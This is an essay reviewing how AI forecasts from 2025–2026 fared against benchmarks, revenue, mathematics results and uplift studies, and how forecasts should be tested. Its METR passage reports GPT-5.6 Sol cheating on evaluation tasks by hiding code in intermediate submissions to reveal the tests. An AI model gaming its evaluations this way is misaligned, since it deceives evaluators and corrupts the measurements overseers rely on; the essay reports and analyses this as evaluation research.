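The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It surveys the same large panel every month, so it can show both who was right and who changed their mind. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a typical wave, with 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves. The superforecasters earned that label mainly by forecasting geopolitical events, which may require different skills from forecasting AI.

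Most of LEAP's numerical questions about AI concern the end of 2026 or later, but AI has already surpassed several of the forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a panel member and co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, collected some of them in October. He compared them with what happened and scored his own predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

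| Question | Forecast | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Below 32% for most of the panel | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |
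| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% for most of the panel | 5.7% |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a continually updated set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard ones in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, five years early. The question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

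The jump was smaller than it sounds, because that set had only 15 hard problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number solved by at least one AI by only two.

Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025 but does not say which problems it covers. It could refer to a later set, or to easier problems, since the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones when the benchmark first appeared. The 33% is the safer figure for LEAP's question. The experts' forecast and Todd's own forecast of 23% were both too low by either figure.

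The time-horizon forecasts went out of date even faster. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best 80% horizon on METR's list was 1.5 hours until 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) noted that this was already close to the median forecasts for the end of December. It was also above the public's median forecast.

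Respondents to the same survey forecast when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in April, AI would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about five and a half months, reaching eight in the autumn of 2026. METR's current tasks are too short to check this reliably.

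In a rough comparison of the two projects, the people with short timelines were clearly more accurate on FrontierMath. The AI Digest respondents, half of whom expected human-level machines by 2030, predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Most LEAP panellists made their forecasts later and knew more, but still expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. However, this is only one benchmark, and within the AI Digest survey, respondents' timelines made no clear difference to their accuracy.

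### Were forecasters too slow across the board?

Todd concluded that almost everyone, including himself, had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He thought superforecasters and the public had done worst, experts had done somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies had generally been too optimistic. Of five formal forecasts he made for LEAP, three were still within his range and two were far too low. He also reviewed his March 2025 article on what AI might do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and judged about three of its predictions to be on track and three or four too slow.

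Todd's explanation of his errors applies to many other forecasters. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or whether AI would return to its older, slower trend. He often forecast something halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. He also misjudged progress from low benchmark scores. When AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees the smaller rise and then expects 10% to become 12% will be much too cautious. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

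Todd's review is informative but not a neutral sample, because he chose the questions, scored himself, and compared some informal statements with others that had precise terms. The review's date matters even more. If AI scores 40% on a test in September 2026, a forecast of 30% by the end of the year was clearly too low, but a forecast of 95% might still come true. A review in October can therefore find many forecasts that were too slow and hardly any that were too fast. For example, Todd thinks his own prediction that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he cannot yet be sure.

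The AI Digest survey does not have this problem, because all its questions came due at the same time. Its respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, and underestimated Cybench scores and revenue. Because these errors went in both directions, a general bias towards slow forecasts is less certain than Todd's title suggests, though the errors on LEAP's FrontierMath question are too large for timing alone to explain.

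Older forecasts do not show one consistent bias either. Participants in an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy that gives its writer's own views. Forecasters have continued to underestimate benchmark progress, but in the recent surveys they underestimated revenue rather than overestimating it.

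Todd advises assuming that what company leaders predict for six months from now will happen in six to 18 months. He calls their predictions only slightly too optimistic, but his range implies a pace multiplier of about 33 to 100% of the predicted speed, compared with 70 to 90% for *AI 2027* in the August check.

The rule also gives no clear answer for longer forecasts. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI in about two years. If leaders are late by at most a year, its forecast would come true by early 2028. If things take up to three times as long as leaders predict, it might not come true until early 2031. Nobody can use predictions about the next six months to tell which version of the rule is right.

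### Mathematics

The largest known errors were about mathematics. In its December 2024 survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate was that AI would not solve an important unsolved mathematical problem until about 2054. One example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

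In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd warns that doing so could take several years. In early October, OpenAI released many more results. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz counted solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, on which the model had spent an average of three hours each.

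There is now a second claim about a Millennium problem. At the end of November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic has used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A proof that Lean accepts is much less likely to contain a mistake than an ordinary one, but people still have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the Riemann Hypothesis.

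If either claim holds up, the researchers' median date was 28 years too late. Even if both fail, AI seems to have solved enough other open problems that 2054 looks far too late for the broader question. Todd did badly here too, giving only a 7% chance by December 2027. LEAP had asked its panel whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one, an easier condition that the Riemann proof would also meet. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the advance. Marcus called his prediction of July 2025 "pure fantasy".

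Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many sceptics rely on the same distinction, but in mathematics the gap has turned out narrower than they expected. However, proofs are easier to check than business plans or new drugs, so the results give little information about how quickly AI will improve at messier work.

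Surveys of AI researchers have sometimes been more accurate. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 of them about 32 milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk after ChatGPT's release, concluded that on the whole they had neither underestimated nor overestimated progress. AI researchers forecast well over six fairly steady years, then missed badly when progress accelerated.

### Output and jobs

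Forecasts about the economy have done better. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. He made the same prediction, even though he thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

The AI companies' fast-growing revenue is compatible with this. $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of the world's output, so revenue can multiply several times before it has much effect on growth figures. Epoch notes Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as those with long timelines do. The survey results mostly fit his description, except that revenue grew faster than even a group with very short timelines expected.

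The success of the economic forecasts is only weak evidence about timelines, because both camps expected a quiet economy in 2026.

More useful economic forecasts resolve in 2030. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for AI progress. All four groups expected essentially no extra economic growth if progress is slow, and an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year if it is moderate. Even with rapid progress, only the AI experts thought growth might exceed 4% a year. These groups could therefore accept that AI is advancing quickly without expecting explosive growth, so economic data will remain a poor test of how capable AI is.

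### What do these results imply about the date of AGI?

After several of the misses, LEAP's experts still expected AGI in about 2050. In the spring of 2026 the Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The definition is demanding, and slow progress in a single occupation could delay the date by years.

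The 2050 figure is also conditional. The Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists will agree that such a system exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it happens at all. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Combining the two answers gives a chance of

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

by 2050. On the same rough calculation, the overall chance does not reach 50% until about 2057. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

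Panellists might also take time to agree that AGI exists, so the forecast date could be later than the date they expect AGI to arrive. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised another LEAP question for the same reason, arguing that asking what a panel will say about AI gives a different answer from asking what AI will do. It recommended asking directly about progress as well. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the issue did not affect its main findings.

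How much to correct the 2050 date for the panel's slow forecasts depends on which forecast one uses. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, roughly 64 months later. It reached 94% after 13 months, almost five times as fast. If AGI also came five times as fast as the experts expected, 2050 would become about 2031. The experts also forecast that AI's time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. If it is actually doubling every four months, progress is about 1.8 times as fast as they expected, and 2050 would become about 2040.

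Both calculations assume that AGI depends on what the benchmark measures. Someone who expects the last obstacles to be messy work, or skills that nobody yet knows how to test, has no reason to adjust their date by either factor. But an expert who put AGI in 2050 because they expected AI to stay poor at mathematics and programming for years has lost that reason and should now expect AGI sooner.

The LEAP panel's estimates of AI's future importance rose slightly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Both times, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 levels for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public. The most common answer among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". About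 three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

The track records do not yet show which group's dates to trust most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 people answered questions about several long-term risks, including AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over a year or two also forecast well over five to eight years. The Institute plans to test this as the tournament's 2030 questions resolve.

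## What can make the evidence hard to read?

Most of the forecasts scored so far had clear answers, but later ones may not. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a time horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. Greenblatt's path to Anthropic's date required a time horizon of about 160 hours that month, so the model fell far short of the checkpoint under the first two scoring methods and easily passed it under the third.

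### Time horizons longer than the tasks

To measure a horizon, METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks and records how often it succeeds at each. For most tasks, it has paid skilled people to do the same work and timed them. It then fits a curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

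The method works well when a model succeeds at the short tasks and fails at the long ones. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most of the tasks, so the curve's position depends on a handful of results. For this reason, METR added a 16-hour limit on reliable readings to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026.

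Cotra, who now works at METR, had trouble scoring one of her own forecasts for this reason. In January she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had been much too conservative, but she did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. The confidence interval is wider than the range she had forecast for the end of the year. If horizons double every four months, going from 5.3 hours to 66 takes about 14 months.

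Testing GPT-5.6 Sol added the problem of cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. It published three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
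|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | n/a |

None of the three ways of scoring the cheating attempts is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating, so counting every cheat as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR thought none of the numbers was robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. On that judgement, AI missed Greenblatt's June checkpoint, though METR had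 not established this by measurement.

The obvious fix is a harder suite, with tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. METR published results from such a suite two weeks ago. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, describes the difficulty. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

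If that second-hand figure is right, it settles some questions that the old suite could not. A work week is about 40 hours, a quarter of what Greenblatt's path required in June, so public models were still well behind that path several months later. It is also far below the three working weeks, at 80% success, that the model published with *AI 2027* gave for the end of this year. But it matches Cotra's 80th percentile. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the work week is a 50% figure and the same ratio holds, the 80% horizon is now about eight hours, which LEAP's median superforecaster expected in 2028 and its median expert in 2030.

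Adding longer tasks will not keep METR's test suite useful for long. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a suite with tasks ten times as long lasts about another year. As tasks get longer, timing people doing them also becomes less practical, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long they take.

METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results. Models have plenty of room to improve on these tasks, which are also closer to what the two camps disagree about. But people have to grade them,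 so they are slower and more expensive to run, and their results are easier to dispute.

### Corrected and replaced benchmarks

A forecaster who predicts a test score assumes the test will stay the same, but the people who maintain it keep finding mistakes. On 3 March METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut equals about five weeks of progress. A correction of that size could decide a bet with a numerical threshold, though it is too small to change anyone's view of AGI.

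METR's headline trend changed much more. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR released a version of the suite with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. On that version, the doubling time for recent models was about 3.5 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. Most of the change probably came from measuring the trend over a shorter, more recent period. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the release, METR had already suspected that horizons were doubling every three to five months from 2024 on, but had data from only six models. Comparing the two headline figures without checking the periods makes it look as if the pace of AI progress doubled that January.

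SWE-bench Verified, the software test on which *AI 2027* got one of its worst grades, had a more serious defect. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If those tests accepted only the solution their writers had in mind, an AI that solved every problem correctly without having seen the expected answers would score about 84%. *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by mid-2025, which may have been nearly impossible to reach without seeing those answers. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

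Epoch AI published a corrected FrontierMath in June, fixing errors that had affected 42% of the problems. Most forecasters on LEAP's panel expected a score below 32% by the end of 2026, which was much too low even allowing for those errors. An AI scored 94% on the corrected version in September. On the assumption most generous to the forecasters, that no AI could have scored on any of the faulty problems, the same AI would have scored about 55% (0.94 × 0.58) on the old version.

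A calculation of this kind is often the easiest repair, because if the verdict holds in the worst case, it does not depend on how the defect is treated. It is better to run the old and new versions of a test on the same models. METR keeps its original horizons on its website next to the newer ones, along with its data and code, so anyone can see how much of a change comes from the models and how much from the test. People writing new forecasting questions should name the version they mean and say what will happen to the question if the version's owner corrects or withdraws it.

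### What uplift studies measure

Uplift is probably the most useful early indicator of takeoff, but estimates of it vary more than those of any other measure in this dispute. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. With AI they took 19% longer, an uplift of about 0.84x. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would be an uplift of 1.25x.

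A later METR study found an uplift from AI of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this estimate was too low. Developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that might forbid them to use it. This problem gets worse as AI improves, since the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out.

Polls of company staff have given much larger figures. In October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

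| Method | People | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial, METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers | 0.84x |
| Later study, METR | Developers willing to work without AI | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Staff survey, Anthropic, 2025 | Employees | 1.2x to 1.4x |
| Staff survey, Anthropic, spring 2026 | Employees | 4x |
| Slack polls, Anthropic, October 2026 | Users of its best internal model | About 12x |
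| Question about a trade, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Researchers | About 1.7x (calculated below) |

Some of the difference is real, because the models of late 2026 are far better than those of early 2025. The methods also measure different things, since a trial leaves out work that people would have skipped without AI. The 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the company.

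Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research gives a rough idea of how much the polls exaggerate. If staff worked 12 times as fast and had no extra computing power, Anthropic's overall progress would be about 2.9 times as fast. By the same formula, the AI Futures Project's November estimate of 1.7 times requires staff to work only about 3.7 times as fast, which is still a much bigger effect than any trial has found.

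OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update published in November, tried a more promising question. It asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the uplift is 100/60, or about 1.7x, which is far below 12x. (In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power.) The choice was hypothetical, and a team that lost the best agents might still have had older ones, which would make the figure too low as a measure of AI's total contribution. But deciding what to give up takes more thought than choosing a multiplier.

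OpenAI's update also gives success rates on real research work. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

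The time horizons that people quote are much longer than the ones Naam calculates for work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI can do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, because the people it pays are new to the project and may take several times as long as someone who works on it every day. The rest is probably because real work is messier. METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

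Estimates of the overall pace have a more basic weakness because they assume that every point on an index stands for the same amount of progress. METR made this assumption about Anthropic's capability index when it estimated that the company's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the assumption doesn't hold for any measure of AI. Nobody knows, for example, whether going from 150 to 160 on an index is as large a step as going from 130 to 140. If later points are easier to gain, steady progress will look like acceleration.

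The best available way to make the evidence easier to read is to use several measures whose errors come from different sources, and to keep each measure unchanged from month to month. OpenAI's task success rates are suitable because a rise from 13% to 35% can be interpreted without an agreed scale of capability. A company could learn more by choosing at random which teams get a new model a month early. This would come closer to testing the output of whole teams, which is what matters, but few companies would want to delay access for half their researchers.

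### Evidence that companies keep private

The most direct evidence about takeoff is inside the AI companies, which decide what to measure and what to publish. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two and said a factor of two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but someone waiting for AI to double the pace of research would have concluded from it that this clearly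 hadn't happened.

Outsiders learned this because Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied data on training runs, unreleased models and staff, and held about 15 interviews. They wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything not already public. METR kept the right to say that material had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

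The remaining evidence can be read in several ways. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on choices in the analysis, and fell to 1.4x when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but readers can't check this.

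Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument for withholding details of training methods, but a weaker one for withholding a count of how many tasks AI completes, which OpenAI publishes.

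METR also depends on companies for access. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic has since promised six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts these arrangements with the stricter independence standards for bank examiners. It also quotes Cotra's view that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

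There are several proposals for getting this evidence from AI companies. OpenAI thinks the law should require them to track and publish indicators of self-improvement. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence. Naam would like companies to compete to publish the most. Mowshowitz reports that in November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that others do the same. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that makes it an assistant. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words. Publishing it reveals little about how a company trains its models, so rivals have less reason to refuse. But much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics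 came from later stages of training, which base-model perplexity does not capture, and companies' figures are comparable only if they all use the same text.

Required reporting with shared definitions would help most, particularly if outside evaluators checked the figures and could publish their conclusions without the company's permission. Until then, a forecaster can write a question about what an evaluator with access will conclude, such as whether METR will state by the end of 2027 that AI has made a company's progress at least three times as fast. Such a question has a clear answer even if the data stay secret, but only if METR gets access again, so it also needs a rule for what happens if no company gives METR access.

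### Pauses and conditional forecasts

Forecasts of dangerous AI are partly meant to change what people do, and in 2026 two AI companies did change course. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and it reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November it had released version 6.2 instead.

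If AGI does not arrive on a predicted date, the forecaster can now blame the pauses. The AI Futures Project addressed this in August by making its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, the group's documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for political delays, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. The new rule makes the forecasts easier to compare and separates predictions about technology from predictions about politics.

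A forecast that holds only if there is no slowdown is harder to refute. Suppose the fast view gives the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and 20% with one, while the slow view gives it 10% either way. If it hasn't arrived by then and there was no slowdown, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.9, and an undecided person's belief in the fast view falls from 50% to 36%. If there was a slowdown, the ratio is 0.8/0.9 and belief falls only to 47%. Since a slowdown removes most of the evidence against the fast view, it matters a lot who decides whether one took place, because the forecast can hardly fail if the forecaster decides after the event.

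Read literally, the condition that progress be as fast as technically feasible is never met, because companies always run some safety tests, obey some laws and keep some computing power for customers. Progress can also slow down without an announced pause. At OpenAI, researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved over from other projects. Some of that work may speed up progress too, and nobody could say how many days of delay the change caused.

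A workable test needs a condition that outsiders can observe. One option is to extend the deadline by a day for every day on which a leading company has publicly halted training of its most capable models. This is generous to the forecaster, since the company's rivals usually carry on, but it limits how far a pause can excuse a missed forecast. The shelved release and its replacement were at most about two months apart. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-month delay would lower the time horizon on a given day by about a third. That could not explain the gap between the one work week that public models had reached and the four weeks that Greenblatt's path gave for June.

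Clock-stopping deals badly with slowdowns that have no clear start or end. For those, forecasters could publish three numbers: the chance of the milestone without a slowdown, the chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown itself. If the fast view in the example above gives a slowdown a 40% chance, its overall forecast is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%

The overall forecast will resolve regardless of what companies or governments do, and forecasters can score the chance of a slowdown separately, with its own resolution criteria. A new law would be the easiest kind of slowdown to put a date on. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Amodei set out what such legislation should contain in a second essay on pacing AI.

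The condition about pauses matters most for the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The group has not said how long a pause would have to last, or how many companies it would have to involve, to count. Agreeing on that would be much easier now than in January 2028.

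## How have the proposals been received?

When the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model on 31 December 2025, several newspapers presented its later dates as a retreat. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay to the "doom timeline". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end.

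### How the press read the changing dates

The Independent put the delay at about three years, but it also compared the 2027 date for superintelligence in *AI 2027* with a new date of 2034, a gap of seven years. The three-year figure is close to how far the forecasters' median dates for AGI had moved. The article also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that his forecast was already later than 2027 when *AI 2027* came out, so a careful reader could have seen that 2027 was the wrong starting point. He made that remark in November, but the newspaper presented it as his explanation of the December model.

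On 27 January the AI Futures Project replied to this article and to others in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror. It said that most of them had confused the most likely year with the median, and that the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied the group was once confident about 2027. Several papers also mistook the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's opinion, although the site used Lifland's settings by default. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not published its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

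In April the group moved its forecasts earlier again, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The press seems to have paid less attention this time. Observer's article that month on the scenario's first anniversary reported the disappointing February grade and an AGI date of 2029 to 2032, but left out the new shift. Readers of the AI Futures Project's own blog responded more to the April update, which has 165 likes and 37 comments, than to the January correction, which has 65 and 10.

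General readers did hear about the much larger changes in November. Mother Jones opened its report with Kokotajlo saying he was "scared, sad, and angry", and with Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine called Christiano's date an outlier and reported that most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

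Few of these articles dealt with whether anyone could test the forecasts. In a partial exception, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent that he disagreed with the scenario's dates but thought it had started important discussions.

### Who has moved the goalposts?

Gary Marcus declared that the forecast had failed before the newspapers did. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025), he cited Kokotajlo's remark that AGI now looked more like "around 2030" and wrote that even Kokotajlo agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry about having been misled.

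Read literally, Marcus had a point, because someone whose median falls in 2030 gives AGI slightly less than an even chance of arriving before then. But Marcus also said flatly that AGI would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Kokotajlo never agreed to that. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's published distribution gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving during that term. If the term ends without AGI, Marcus will have been right, but the result will favour someone who was certain of it over Kokotajlo by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.72, or about 1.4. That would move an undecided person from 50% to 58% confidence in Marcus's view.

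Marcus's prediction is still open, as is his older one that events would probably look nothing like *AI 2027*. His claim that Kokotajlo agrees with him is out of date, because by November 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought AI might well be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Critics often say that forecasters like Kokotajlo push the date back whenever it gets close. The group's January correction lists his medians since 2018, so this can be checked. From December 2022 to January 2025 his median stayed at 2027, so the time left until his forecast date for AGI fell from about four and a half years to about two and a half. A forecaster who was keeping AGI at a safe distance would have moved the date. Over the next twelve months he did move it, and the time left rose to almost five years. A forecaster can be consistent and still move his median later, but a critic who began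 paying attention in 2025 had only seen the date pushed back.

A better complaint about the list is that it mixes milestones. One entry is the date of a "point of no return", and another is the date when AI can do 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely. Some of the apparent change in his forecast may therefore come from the difference between milestones.

Sceptics have also shortened their timelines. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, on how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought AGI might be ten or 20 years away, while people with long ones did not expect it in the next 30. Many who now call their timelines long expect human-level AI in ten or 20 years. This is not dishonest if they say they have changed their minds. Ben West, commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum post in May 2026,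 thought most sceptics had done so. He said others claimed never to have believed in long timelines, which he found less noble, though they had ended up with the same view.

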